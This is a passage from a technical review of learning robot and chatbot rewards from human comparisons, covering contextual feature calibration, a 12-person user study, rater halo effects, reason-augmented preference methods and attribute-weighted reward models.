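A useful extra baseline would be a robot that also fits three weights to the same hand-written base features, but does not calibrate those features to context. Suppose that only stove distance depends on context, that all three weights are 1, and that distances and heats are spread evenly and independently. With unlimited answers, this robot would order roughly 84% of pairs correctly, according to an approximate calculation that treats reward gaps as normally distributed.

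Five answers would not get the simple robot to 84%, and the real distances are not spread so evenly. But the best shared network in the block setting reached only 65% after five queries and 70% after ten, and the simple robot might well beat both figures. If it did, much of the measured lead would come from having three sensible features with one weight each, and the rest from calibration. The reported accuracies don't show how much of the lead comes from each.

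Ignoring context could still be unacceptable in practice, because the simple robot would make many of its mistakes when the stove's heat matters most. An average over random pairs would understate the harm.

#### Naming the feature that depends on context

In the first experiment, someone tells the robot which feature depends on context. It can then use all 100 queries to calibrate that feature and leave the other two unchanged, which is correct in the simulations. The shared networks don't get this information. A person could plausibly provide it, since most people know that heat affects how far a hand should be from a stove. But if they overlooked a second feature that depends on context, the robot would leave it uncalibrated.

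This advantage disappears in the second experiment because every feature needs calibrating. The average lead of 6.6 points in that experiment is therefore a fairer estimate than the 14.9-point lead that the headline figure is based on, although the other advantages remain.

#### A shared choice model and shared tuning

The simulated people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and both methods fit models that assume the same formula. This helps both methods, and it probably affects their absolute accuracies more than the comparison between them. Both would do worse with people who are distracted or who judge only what stands out in a pair.

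Forsey-Smerek and colleagues chose the settings for reward learning by accuracy on the same ten test rewards they used for evaluation, which tends to inflate results. However, they did this for both methods, and they tried more kinds of reward head for the baselines, including small neural networks as well as weighted sums.

They did all this tuning in the block setting, so the cup and utensil settings provide a partial check on whether tuning explains the lead. In the conditions with one context-dependent feature, the average lead at five queries was 14.0 points in the block setting, 10.7 in the cup setting and 10.6 in the utensil setting, so most of the lead remained in the two settings not used for tuning. Tuning could explain some of the block setting's extra three points, but so could differences between the features.

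The researchers treated the methods less evenly when choosing settings for the earlier stage. They tuned the calibrated features using the error against the true features, which no real robot could calculate. For the shared networks, they used accuracy on the training rewards and tuned only the version with 50 heads, then applied those settings to the others. The version with 10 heads was often stronger, and it might have done better with its own settings.

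Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave the baselines an advantage by comparing their method, in each condition, with whichever baseline version scored highest on the test rewards. The versions differed in the number of heads and in whether the network was frozen. Someone building a robot would have to choose a version beforehand and would sometimes choose a worse one.

#### Skipping "equal" answers

The robot with calibrated features skipped "equal" answers to reward preference queries, so ten queries means ten answers that express a preference. The simulated person may have seen more than ten pairs. The baselines kept "equal" answers because skipping them didn't improve the baselines' accuracy.

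Near-ties in reward hardly affect the number of questions needed in the simulations. On average, about 956 of every 1,000 test pairs had rewards that differed by more than 0.01. If training pairs were similar, ten usable answers would take between 10 and 11 questions. The worst test set had only 394 such pairs, which would mean about 25 questions, but most of the test sets with many ties came from a single reward in which only one feature mattered.

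Getting ten usable answers would take about 13 questions if real people called a quarter of the pairs equal, and 20 if they called half of them equal.

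## Whether people can judge one feature alone

The simulated people in these experiments judged stove distance with a formula that ignored everything else. A real person comparing the same two scenes also sees a knife and a bystander, and may not be able to ignore them. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ran an in-person study with 12 participants to find out whether real people can teach a robot this way.

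### A session in the study

The participants were between 22 and 65 years old, with an average age of 29, and received 25 dollars for a session of 70 to 90 minutes. They first practised on 50 contextual feature queries about laptop distance. They then answered 100 queries about the hand's distance from a stove and 100 about its distance from a person, in scenes where the robot held a utensil. Half of the participants started with the stove queries and the rest with the person queries.

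Before each round, participants wrote one or two sentences about how they wanted the stove's heat or the utensil's sharpness to affect the distance. The expected time was 8 to 10 minutes per hundred queries, or about five to six seconds per answer.

A laptop then trained three versions of the calibrated feature, one on the first 25 answers, one on the first 50 and one on all 100. Participants compared these with the base feature, which uses no answers. The program showed the four models under neutral names, each as a cloud of 5,000 hand positions with lighter colours for higher scores. A slider changed the heat or the utensil. Participants rated each model from 1 to 7 on four statements, such as whether the robot accurately perceives their preferences, for a total of 4 to 28. They also ranked the models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

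| Answers used | Rating, stove distance | Rating, distance to person | Rating, both | Rank, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base feature) | 13.7 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 3.29 |
| 25 | 18.3 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 1.79 |

The average rating per statement rose from about 3 out of 7 for the base feature to 5.7 for the model trained on all 100 answers. An analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than expected by chance, showed a significant effect of the number of answers (F(3,33) = 19.49, p < 0.001) and no reliable difference between the two features. After correction for multiple comparisons, all three trained models scored significantly higher than the base feature, and the model trained on 50 answers scored higher than the one trained on 25.

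Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.427 for the main effect, but this value of F implies 0.64. The printed averages and standard deviations give 0.427 for generalised eta squared, a related measure that also counts the differences between participants as unexplained variation. The reported figure therefore seems to be calculated correctly but mislabelled.

Doubling the number of answers from 50 to 100 added only 0.4 points. Perhaps 50 answers were enough, at least with eight levels of heat and four utensils instead of the continuous contexts used in the simulations. Participants may also have grown careless in the second half, and a study of 12 people could easily miss a difference of a point or two. If 50 answers are enough, calibrating three features would take about 15 minutes instead of 30.

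Twenty-five answers seem too few for the stove feature. Participants rated the 25-answer model 4.6 points above the base feature, but both had an average rank of 3.08.

### What the ratings can and cannot show

The base feature was easy to beat because it ignores context, so its picture stayed the same when participants moved the slider. Participants who had just spent ten minutes teaching the robot that heat matters could probably spot this at once. One of the four statements was also about whether the learned relationship was responsive to the participant's input, which a base feature cannot be. The difference between the models trained on 25 and 50 answers is better evidence, because both change with context and participants had no obvious way to tell which had more data.

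Nobody knows the true calibrated feature of a real person, so the researchers could not measure errors as they did in simulation. They could have tested whether the model trained on a participant's first 50 answers predicts the other 50, but they report only ratings and ranks. They could also have asked about some pairs twice to see how consistent people's answers are.

No participants answered ordinary preference queries, so the study provides no evidence that real people find the contextual feature query easier or that a robot learns more from it. The researchers also did not use the participants' features to learn a reward, so the reduction in preference queries and the gains in reward accuracy have been shown only with simulated people.

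The conditions were also favourable, since the utensils were coloured, no laptop was in view and the instructions named the relevant context. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave these instructions to be able to display each learned feature against a single contextual element. At home, nobody would tell the owner to think about heat, and the owner might think about several parts of the context at once.

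The display could hide mistakes because the program kept the utensil's sharpness at its lowest value while the slider changed the stove's heat. If a knife had influenced a participant's answers about the stove, the picture they rated would not have shown the error. It would have shown an influence from the distance to the person, as a dark patch around the person. The high ratings therefore suggest that participants did not badly confuse the two distances, but they are weak evidence that sharpness did not affect the answers about the stove.

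### How much people's wishes differ

The sentences that participants wrote before each round show what they wanted to teach. For distance to the person, six of the 12 gave the general rule that sharper utensils should stay farther away. The other six described five variations:

- Two people added that a spoon and a spatula are equally sharp.
- One wanted the knife very far away, the fork at half an arm's length, and the spoon and spatula no closer than a hand's length.
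- One did not mind where the spoon and spatula were, but wanted the fork and knife outside a certain range.
- One also did not mind about the spoon and spatula, but wanted the knife farther away than the fork, up to a distance beyond which neither mattered.
- One wanted a zone of personal space that no utensil should enter, with a larger zone for sharper objects.

Seven people shared the general rule that the hand should stay farther from a hotter stove. The other five each had their own version. One wanted the hand at least half the width of the countertop away whenever the stove was on, which is more like a switch than a gradual effect. Another wanted the distance to increase with heat except when the robot was holding a spatula. The network could learn that exception because its input includes the utensil. But the stove slider changed only the heat, so this participant could not check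 whether the network had learned it.

A third participant wanted the hand to stay outside a circle around the stove and wrote that the context "does not really matter". This person took the context to be the utensil, even though the instructions had named the stove's heat. The participant's sentence doesn't mention heat, so it is unclear whether they wanted the circle to remain when the stove is off. Half of the participants had answered a hundred questions about sharpness just before starting on the stove, and the coloured utensils may have kept their attention on sharpness.

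These counts measure agreement only roughly. A single reviewer sorted the sentences and put the vague ones together, so two people in the same group might want very different distances from a hot stove, and someone who specified half an arm's length for a fork might agree with everyone in the general group. People were also answering a question about how heat should affect the distance, which makes "the hotter, the farther" the obvious reply. With only 12 people, the 95% interval for the share who hold the general rule about the person runs from 21% to 79%.

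A better measure would be how often participants agreed on each pair, which would show directly how well one person's answers predict another's. The study's data would allow this, since all the participants answered the same hundred pairs, but Forsey-Smerek and colleagues do not report it.

#### Pooling answers from several people

Suppose a manufacturer pools its customers' answers to calibrate the robot once for all of them. One pair shows a spoon close to a person and then farther away. Customers who want personal space pick the farther spoon, and customers who think spoons are harmless say "equal". The training procedure multiplies the loss for "equal" answers by ten, so if the two groups are the same size, the best fit gives the farther spoon a 55% chance of being chosen, which is almost the same as treating the two positions as equal. Even if nine in ten customers wanted personal space,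 the best fit would be only 74%, whereas training on those customers' answers alone would put it close to 100%.

Asking more customers would not help, because the pooled feature is an average of two rules and fits neither group. The robot could learn the rules separately if it knew who gave each answer, but each group would then have to provide its own answers.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues conclude that a general rule could be a useful starting point but that robots still need to learn individual variations. This seems right for rules like "the hotter, the farther", which none of the 24 written statements reversed outright. A manufacturer could install such a rule and let each owner correct it. The study did not test how many answers the corrections would take, and that number would determine how much of the calibration work customers can share.

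### The halo effect

People struggle to rate one quality independently of the others. In 1920, Edward Thorndike reported that raters tended to think of a person as good or inferior in general and let that impression influence their ratings of particular qualities. He called this the halo effect. A related explanation is that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Someone asked which scene is better in terms of stove distance might instead judge which scene looks safer.

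Asking about one quality at a time may reduce the problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) compared online workers who rated reviews and profiles on several criteria at once with workers who rated one criterion at a time. The first group gave more ratings in the middle of the five-point scale, and this smaller spread suggests a halo effect. The result supports Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' decision to ask a hundred questions about one feature before moving to the next. But the spread is indirect evidence, since workers with more to judge might also choose middling scores to save effort.

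#### Confident answers and factual errors

Even when people have clear instructions to judge one criterion, other features of the text can still affect their judgement. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check text written by language models for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and irrelevance. Some of the texts were distractors, which answered a different request from the one shown. A distractor is irrelevant by design, but it should contain no more factual errors than the model's other answers, and workers were instructed to judge facts in absolute terms.

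The workers nevertheless reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the distractors, but not more repetition or worse formatting. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a text and then expect a bad text to contain more errors.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the language models write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

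The researchers designed the experiment, so their own ratings are not strictly unbiased, as they acknowledge. But the distractor experiment does not depend on those ratings, and it also found that one attribute affected judgements of another.

More recent work finds similar effects from information unrelated to the criterion. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels attributing a comment to a person or an AI system biased people's ratings of its logic more than they biased language models' ratings. Whether the comment contained a fallacy affected people's confidence in their ratings much less than it affected the ratings, so asking participants how sure they are may be a poor way to find biased answers. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that labels naming the author shifted both people's and language models' judgements of literary style on individual criteria.

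Having a language model answer the questions would not remove the problem either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had language models assess business models. Adding a sentence that said a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business model changed the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

#### From text to a robot's hand

It is unclear how much of this applies to distances in a kitchen. Seeing where a robot's hand is takes less effort than checking a fact. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers agreed most about refusals, which are easy to spot (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and least about factual errors (0.64). Judging distance from a stove is probably more like spotting a refusal than finding a factual error.

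But people can still misjudge features that are easy to check. The same workers wrongly perceived assertive texts as less repetitive, even though repetition is also fairly easy to see. To answer the contextual feature query, a person also has to decide how well a distance suits the stove's heat, and most people have probably never thought about where the limit lies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whichever criteria are salient. Naming one feature should narrow the choice of criteria, but a participant may still make up the limit during the first few questions and change it later.

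Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters as partial remedies. The 50 practice questions provided some of this preparation. Merker and colleagues also found that people gave more informative demonstrations after explanations that named a feature. Neither shows how much contamination remains once a person attends to the right feature.

### What contamination does to a calibrated feature

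The damage depends on what leaks into the answers. Suppose Ana has true weights of 2 for stove distance, 1 for distance to the person and 1 for nearness to the counter. Her attention slips as it did with the laptop, but this time she adds 0.3 times her score for distance to the person when she judges stove distance. After rescaling, the robot's stove feature is:

$$\hat\phi_{\text{stove}} = \frac{f_{\text{stove}} + 0.3\,f_{\text{person}}}{1.3}$$

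Here $f_{\text{stove}}$ and $f_{\text{person}}$ are her true scores, each from 0 to 1. If the robot has learned the other features correctly and asks enough preference questions, it can still find her exact reward:

| | True weight | Weight the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stove distance | 2 | 2.6 |
| Distance to the person | 1 | 0.4 |
| Nearness to the counter | 1 | 1 |

The stove feature now includes some of Ana's concern for the person, so the fitted weight on distance to the person shrinks. The robot behaves correctly, but anyone who reads the weights will think she cares 6.5 times as much about the stove as about the person, when the true ratio is 2.

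The compensation fails if someone changes one weight by hand. Suppose Ana fits the robot with a heatproof hand and sets the stove weight to zero. The weight on distance to the person stays at 0.4 instead of returning to 1, so the robot will carry a knife closer to the person than she wants. The robot avoids this error if it asks new preference questions and refits all the weights, as in the procedure of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues.

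Refitting cannot correct a leak from something that has no separate feature. If clutter on the table makes a position look unsafe and the reward has no feature for clutter, the robot will treat clutter as part of stove distance. Similarly, a model that learned a "factual accuracy" feature from the crowdworkers who rated the assertive texts would give higher scores to a confident tone, and no choice of weights could remove that bonus unless tone were a separate feature. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on overall human preferences also favors a confident tone. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, a language model trained with a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested.

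If Ana marks down every position by the same amount when the robot holds a knife, the penalty is like the general bonus for a cooler stove, and it matters only when the robot can choose between utensils. But if the knife makes her want the robot to stay farther from the stove, the knife changes the shape of the feature, and the robot will take unnecessary detours whenever it carries one.

Contamination is worst when a person replaces the question with "Which do you prefer?" If Ana did this for every feature, each calibrated feature would rank situations by her overall preferences at the time. Any combination of the features with positive weights would give the same ranking. The robot could not represent a change in her priorities, so calibrating the features separately would have achieved nothing.

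Complete substitution seems unlikely in the study of 12 people, because participants would have seen a picture of stove distance that was largely about the person. They could have missed partial substitution. The existing answers could be used to test for it, since each participant judged the same hundred pairs once for the stove and once for the person. If participants often substituted their overall preference, their two sets of answers would agree more often than their written rules predict, and they would be less likely to choose a scene with sharper utensils even when the question was about the stove.

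## Questions that ask which feature decided a choice

The contextual feature query works only if people can ignore the rest of the scene when they judge stove distance. Several other methods ask the usual question about which option the person prefers, then ask why. This gives the robot more information per pair, and people are used to giving reasons for their choices. But the reason for an overall choice usually depends on both the person's priorities and the context, so the second answer doesn't necessarily help the robot separate the two.

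### Naming the feature that mattered most

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, wanted to learn how people would like an autonomous car to drive. Their program showed two movements of a simulated car and asked which one the person preferred. It then asked which feature was "most responsible for the difference" in preference, such as speed or distance to other cars. They assumed that people tend to name the feature with the largest product of weight and difference:

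$$P(\text{name } k) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_k\,|\Phi_k(A) - \Phi_k(B)|}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, w_j\,|\Phi_j(A) - \Phi_j(B)|}}$$

Here $\Phi_k$ is feature $k$ added up over the whole movement, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\beta$ is higher for people who name features more consistently. The formula needs positive weights, because a strongly disliked feature would have a negative weight and the formula would predict that the person hardly ever names it. When Basu and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from real answers, they used the absolute value of the product, which avoids this problem.

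To update its beliefs about the weights, the robot multiplies the probability of the person's feature answer by the Bradley–Terry probability of their choice. This treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known, so a person can pick the wrong movement and still name the right feature.

The second answer is most useful when one option is better in every respect. Suppose the hand in situation C is farther from the stove than in situation D (0.8 against 0.3) and also nearer the counter (0.9 against 0.2). Another owner, Fay, cares twice as much about the counter as about a hot stove, while Ben has the opposite priorities. With a $\beta$ of 1 and each weight multiplied by its saliency, they and Ana would answer as follows:

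| | Stove weight × saliency | Counter weight × saliency | Chance of picking C | Chance of naming the stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, hot stove | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 85% | 57% |
| Fay, hot stove | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | 87% | 29% |
| Ben, warm stove | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 | 77% | 45% |
| Ana, warm stove | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 77% | 45% |

Ben and Fay make nearly the same choices at a hot stove but give different reasons, so the robot learns about their weights much faster if it asks for reasons. At a warm stove, Ana and Ben make the same choices and give the same reasons. Asking for reasons there measures the same product of weight and saliency as asking for choices, so it doesn't separate weight from saliency. Asking at several temperatures could help, as it does with choices, but Basu and colleagues' reward function has one fixed weight per feature and doesn't include context, so their robot would average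 over the temperatures.

#### Results with drivers

In simulations with seven driving features and up to 40 queries, the robot learned the true weights faster when it also asked which feature decided each choice. Basu and colleagues then had ten students answer 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without it. In ten new traffic situations, the students chose between movements based on the two learned rewards. They picked the one from the queries with the feature question 74% of the time.

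The robot that asked for features received up to 40 answers from each student, while the other robot received 20. The study therefore shows that the feature question is worth adding when someone is already answering the robot's questions, but not that it is better than asking for another comparison.

Easier pairs may also explain part of the result. In a pilot study with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated a consistency multiplier of 5.65 for choices in feature-augmented queries and 1.6 in ordinary ones. At a reward gap of 0.5, people would pick the better option 94% of the time in feature-augmented queries and 69% of the time in ordinary ones. One explanation they offer is that their algorithm selected pairs that differed in only a few features, to make the second question more useful. A robot could also select such pairs without asking which feature decided the choice.

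People can't always say which feature mattered. In one test, letting simulated people answer "I don't know" raised the probability the robot assigned to the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When the robot also took these answers into account while choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues had expected an improvement and suspect that their rule for choosing questions works badly with this model of the person.

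### Drawing conclusions from what people leave out

If someone explains a choice by mentioning colour and shape, a listener will probably assume that weight didn't matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this inference to get more information from each answer. In its example, a forager compares two mushrooms and says which one they prefer overall and which they prefer on individual features, such as size. The forager can also describe in words which features were important.

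The questions about individual features resemble the contextual feature query. The program scores each feature separately and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to those scores, without the weights. How much the person cares about size therefore affects the overall choices but not the predicted answers about size. The program minimises a sum of the loss for overall choices and the loss for single features, and the best-performing version counts the two equally.

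This separates a feature's value from its weight but leaves out context. Each feature's score depends only on that feature, so a hand at distance 0.8 would have to score the same whether the stove is warm or hot. Respondents are also asked for a preference, so someone who doesn't care about mushroom size has no answer to give.

#### Swapping the unmentioned features

The program can use the descriptions to create extra training data. Peng and colleagues give an example with two options, ⟨0, 1⟩ and ⟨10, 2⟩, each with two features. The person prefers the first option and says the first feature was the reason, perhaps because it measures poison. The program treats the second feature as irrelevant, swaps its values between the options, and records that the person would also prefer ⟨0, 2⟩ to ⟨10, 1⟩.

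The preferred option is 1 lower on the second feature in the original pair and 1 higher in the new pair. A large positive or negative weight on that feature would make one of the two choices harder to explain, so training pushes the weight towards zero.

The number of new pairs grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. In the experiments, each mushroom has six features. If a person mentions only one, the program can swap any combination of the other five and create up to 31 new pairs. If the person mentions three, it can create up to seven, and if the person mentions all six, it can't create any. In simulations, the full method needed fewer examples to learn accurate rewards than learning from overall comparisons alone, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered.

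Peng and colleagues distinguish between a feature that is irrelevant in general and one that is irrelevant for the values in a particular context. They make the second, more cautious assumption, so the program swaps only values that appear in the pair. But their reward still has one fixed weight per feature. Suppose Ben chooses between two positions near a cold stove and mentions only the counter. Swapping the stove distances gives a new answer that is correct for a cold stove, but fitting the reward to that answer lowers the weight on stove distance at every temperature.

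Giving the reward access to the stove's heat would help, but then the swaps could produce false answers. Suppose Ben prefers a hand 0.1 from a cold stove to a hand 0.9 from a stove on full heat. If he explains that the stove is off, the program swaps the distances, and the new answer is correct. If he says only that the distance is fine, the program swaps the heats and records the false answer that he would rather have the hand 0.1 from the hot stove than 0.9 from the cold one. When a feature's importance depends on context, a person may not mention the context even though it affected the choice.

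#### The extra work for people

Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online, 12 for each type of question, and each person answered 30 queries. The rewards learned from their answers confirmed the pattern in the simulations. However, the researchers gave participants reward functions to use instead of their own preferences and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the study tested whether people can explain a rule they have just read. People may find it harder to explain preferences they have never put into words, such as their wishes about a stove.

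Participants who compared every feature found the task harder than those who gave only overall preferences (p = 0.02) and took longer (p = 0.03). Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase in difficulty or time. This is surprising because, according to the study, they gave these descriptions in addition to the feature comparisons. With 12 people per group, the difference could easily be chance, and the lack of a significant increase doesn't show that descriptions add no difficulty or time.

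### Tying a preference to a stated reason

The methods so far need a list of features that the person can choose from. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, replace the list with a short reason in ordinary language, to prevent a robot from learning the wrong cause of a preference. If a person always chooses a large red cube over a small blue one, the robot can't tell whether the person cares about size or colour unless the person also gives a reason, such as "the cube is larger".

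Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a list of numbers, $\psi$, and the description of the task into another list, $\theta$. A neural network turns each movement $\tau$ into a list of the same length, $\phi(\tau)$. The reward is the product $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$, which adds up the products of matching entries. ReCouPLe splits it into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

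$$r(\tau) = \underbrace{\frac{(\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi)\,(\psi\cdot\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}}_{\text{explained by the reason}} + \; r_{\perp}(\tau)$$

Suppose these are the values partway through training, when the person has picked the movement with the larger cube and given its size as the reason:

| Movement | Explained by the reason | Remainder | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger cube | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
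| Smaller cube | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The model wrongly gives the smaller cube a higher reward, perhaps because of its colour. Ordinary training would raise the larger cube's total in any way that fits the data, so the model could learn a colour that happens to go with size. ReCouPLe instead applies the Bradley–Terry loss only to the column explained by the reason, so training widens the gap of 0.8. One version also penalises the squared difference between the remainders, here 1.44, to stop them from explaining the choice. A more lenient version lets the remainders differ but trains the model so that the reason accounts for more of the gap. A further penalty stops the reason from accounting for the whole reward.

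#### Where the gains come from

To test this, Hwang and colleagues simulated a robot arm with two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. When the robot had to pick up the larger cube, the stricter version of ReCouPLe ordered 82% of the swapped pairs correctly. A model trained on that task without reasons ordered 54% correctly, which is close to chance. The ratio matches the paper's claim of up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy under distribution shift (a change between training and test conditions).

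A baseline that adapts the method of Peng and colleagues also received the reasons and reached 62%, so ReCouPLe scored about 1.3 times as high. But when the robot trained on four tasks, ReCouPLe's stricter version scored 86% on pulling the larger cube, below the baseline's 91%. ReCouPLe's advantage was much larger with camera images as input. In the two-task version, it scored 71% on picking up the larger cube, against the baseline's 29%.

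Reasons are useful even when people give them only occasionally. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the stricter version still ordered 78% of the swapped pairs correctly in the picking task.

Hwang and colleagues' other headline claim is that ReCouPLe doubles the baselines' policy performance on new tasks. A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its actions. They trained reward models on three tasks and tested them on a new one, picking up a puck and placing it on a goal. ReCouPLe ordered 63% to 66% of the new pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the baselines. The researchers then trained policies on recorded movements scored by the learned rewards. The result is promising, but it comes from a single new task. On one of the training tasks, pushing a puck past a wall, ReCouPLe's reward accuracy was about five to eight points lower than the baselines'.

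#### What a simulated reason depends on

No person gave a reason in any of these experiments. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube is larger, or a paraphrase of that. In the puck tasks, the program drew reasons at random, favouring those with a large product of weight and feature difference. This rule is almost the same as that of Basu and colleagues, but it makes a feature less likely to be named if it favours the rejected movement. The reasons therefore mix saliency with preference in the same way.

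The reward doesn't undo the mixing. Its formula has one term that resembles a feature's value, $\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi$, and one that resembles the feature's weight, $\psi\cdot\theta$. The second term comes from how the language model represents the reason and the task, and it stays fixed during training. If Ana cares twice as much as Fay about avoiding collisions, the network has to store that difference in $\phi$, along with any effect of context, so there is no separate weight to refit when Ana's priorities change.

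Free-form reasons have an advantage over a list of features because a person can mention the context. "Because the stove is hot" includes the stove's state, which "because of stove distance" leaves out. ReCouPLe treats each reason as a single direction, but another method could try to divide it into a feature and a context.

### Marking which features count in a context

ReCouPLe treats the colour of a cube as a distraction, but other features are distractions only some of the time. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous car that should usually ignore the speed of cars in the next lane. If one of those cars runs a red light, the autonomous car shouldn't follow. At a pedestrian crossing, however, a braking car may be the only sign of a person the autonomous car cannot see.

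One method asks people to mark which features a reliable model should use for each input. It trains one model to predict these marks for unmarked inputs, then trains a second model to make the decision. While the second model trains, a program deletes or scrambles the features that shouldn't be used, so the model can't rely on them.

Marks can help even when only a small share of the examples have them. In a bird recognition task, the background was useful only when the bird was blurred or cropped. Marking 10% of the training images raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 67% under ordinary training to 73%, about the same as for methods given the context of every image. On recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company, marks on 20% of the annotated examples reduced the error in predicting a vehicle's path from 0.817 to 0.774. The test scenes contained only the road users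 that people considered relevant.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore learn the effect of context separately, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues do, and reuse it for inputs without marks. But a mark only switches a feature on or off, which is too coarse for a warm stove. Their tasks also have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's priorities. If the task were to predict Ben's choices and he didn't care about the robot's hand, the best predictor would ignore stove distance at every temperature, so the correct mark would be "off" even for a hot stove.

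### Reward models that weight attributes by prompt

Chatbots raise a similar problem, with the user's prompt as the context. Safety matters a lot when someone asks about dangerous chemicals and very little when they ask for help with algebra. Developers train chatbots with reward models that score responses, and some of these models score several attributes separately and then combine the scores.

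In the Concept Bottleneck Reward Model, which Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, c_k(x, y)$$

One network predicts the scores $c_k$ for ten concepts, including correctness, safety and readability. Another predicts the weights $w_k$ from the prompt alone. To train the scores, Laguna and colleagues ask which of two responses is better on one named concept, a question much like the contextual feature query. To need fewer labels, their program selects the pairs and concepts whose labels should most reduce the model's uncertainty. This improved the concept predictions faster than random selection did, but left the accuracy of the predicted overall preferences about the same.

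The weights are learned from overall preferences, so they still confuse saliency with preference. If the safety weight is high for a prompt, safety may be especially salient there, or the people who judged that prompt may care a lot about safety. The concept questions can't distinguish these explanations because both responses always answer the same prompt. As with pairs at a single temperature, the answers show which response is safer but not how much safety matters for that prompt compared with others.

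Their experiments could not test whether the model learns the effect of context. GPT-4o compared the responses on each concept, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of its scores. They don't mention changing the weights from prompt to prompt. If the weights were the same for every prompt, there was no effect of context for the model to learn.

In the earlier *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) learned prompt-dependent weights from preference datasets. They trained a model, ArmoRM, to predict 19 attribute ratings, froze it, and then trained a small network to choose the weights. Freezing the attributes before fitting the weights resembles the procedure of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, but ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of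 reward models, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size. The comparison did not include a version with fixed weights, so the gain can't be attributed to prompt-dependent weighting alone.

If all the variation in weights between prompts comes from saliency, a developer could adjust such a model for a user who decided to care half as much about safety by halving the safety weight for every prompt. But ArmoRM's weights come from ten datasets, which may contain different kinds of prompts judged by people or models with different priorities. The network could then learn to vary its weights by prompt when the underlying difference is between judges. *MiCRo* (2025) describes a related difficulty in personalising reward models, which is that meaningful weights are hard to choose from a prompt without a clear signal of what the user intends. Its method uses extra information,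 such as the user's instructions or past interactions, to guide the choice.

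## Directing attention to a feature or holding behaviour fixed

A stated reason helps a robot interpret a choice that someone has already made. A robot can also isolate a feature by naming it before the person acts, or by repeating a movement while the person changes the scene. Three methods from 2026 do this. Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu developed one for demonstrations and one for comparisons. A group at the University of Illinois developed the third, which uses changes to the scene.

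### Neglected features in demonstrations

In a demonstration, a person guides the robot's arm through a task. Someone showing it how to carry a coffee cup may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether this person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which they presented at a robotics conference in July 2026, Merker and colleagues describe this by multiplying each weight by an attention factor. The probability that a person demonstrates movement $\tau$ is:

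$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i a_i\, w_i\, \Phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on feature $i$, $\Phi_i(\tau)$ is the feature summed over the movement, and $a_i$ is how consistently the person attends to it. Suppose Ana cares a lot about the laptop but forgets about it while teaching, so her weight is 2 and her attention is 0. Fay pays attention to the laptop but doesn't mind where it is, so her weight is 0 and her attention is 1. The product of weight and attention is 0 for both, so they give the robot the same sort of demonstrations.

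This is the same algebra that makes weight and saliency hard to separate, but the robot should treat the two factors differently. A hot stove makes distance more important, and the robot should act on that. Ana's lapse happened by chance during the lesson, so the robot should correct for it.

#### Flagging a feature by its variance

The robot starts by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature's values should cluster more tightly if the person is careful about it than if they neglect it. But some features vary more than others whatever the person does, so the robot needs an estimate of how much each feature would vary in both cases.

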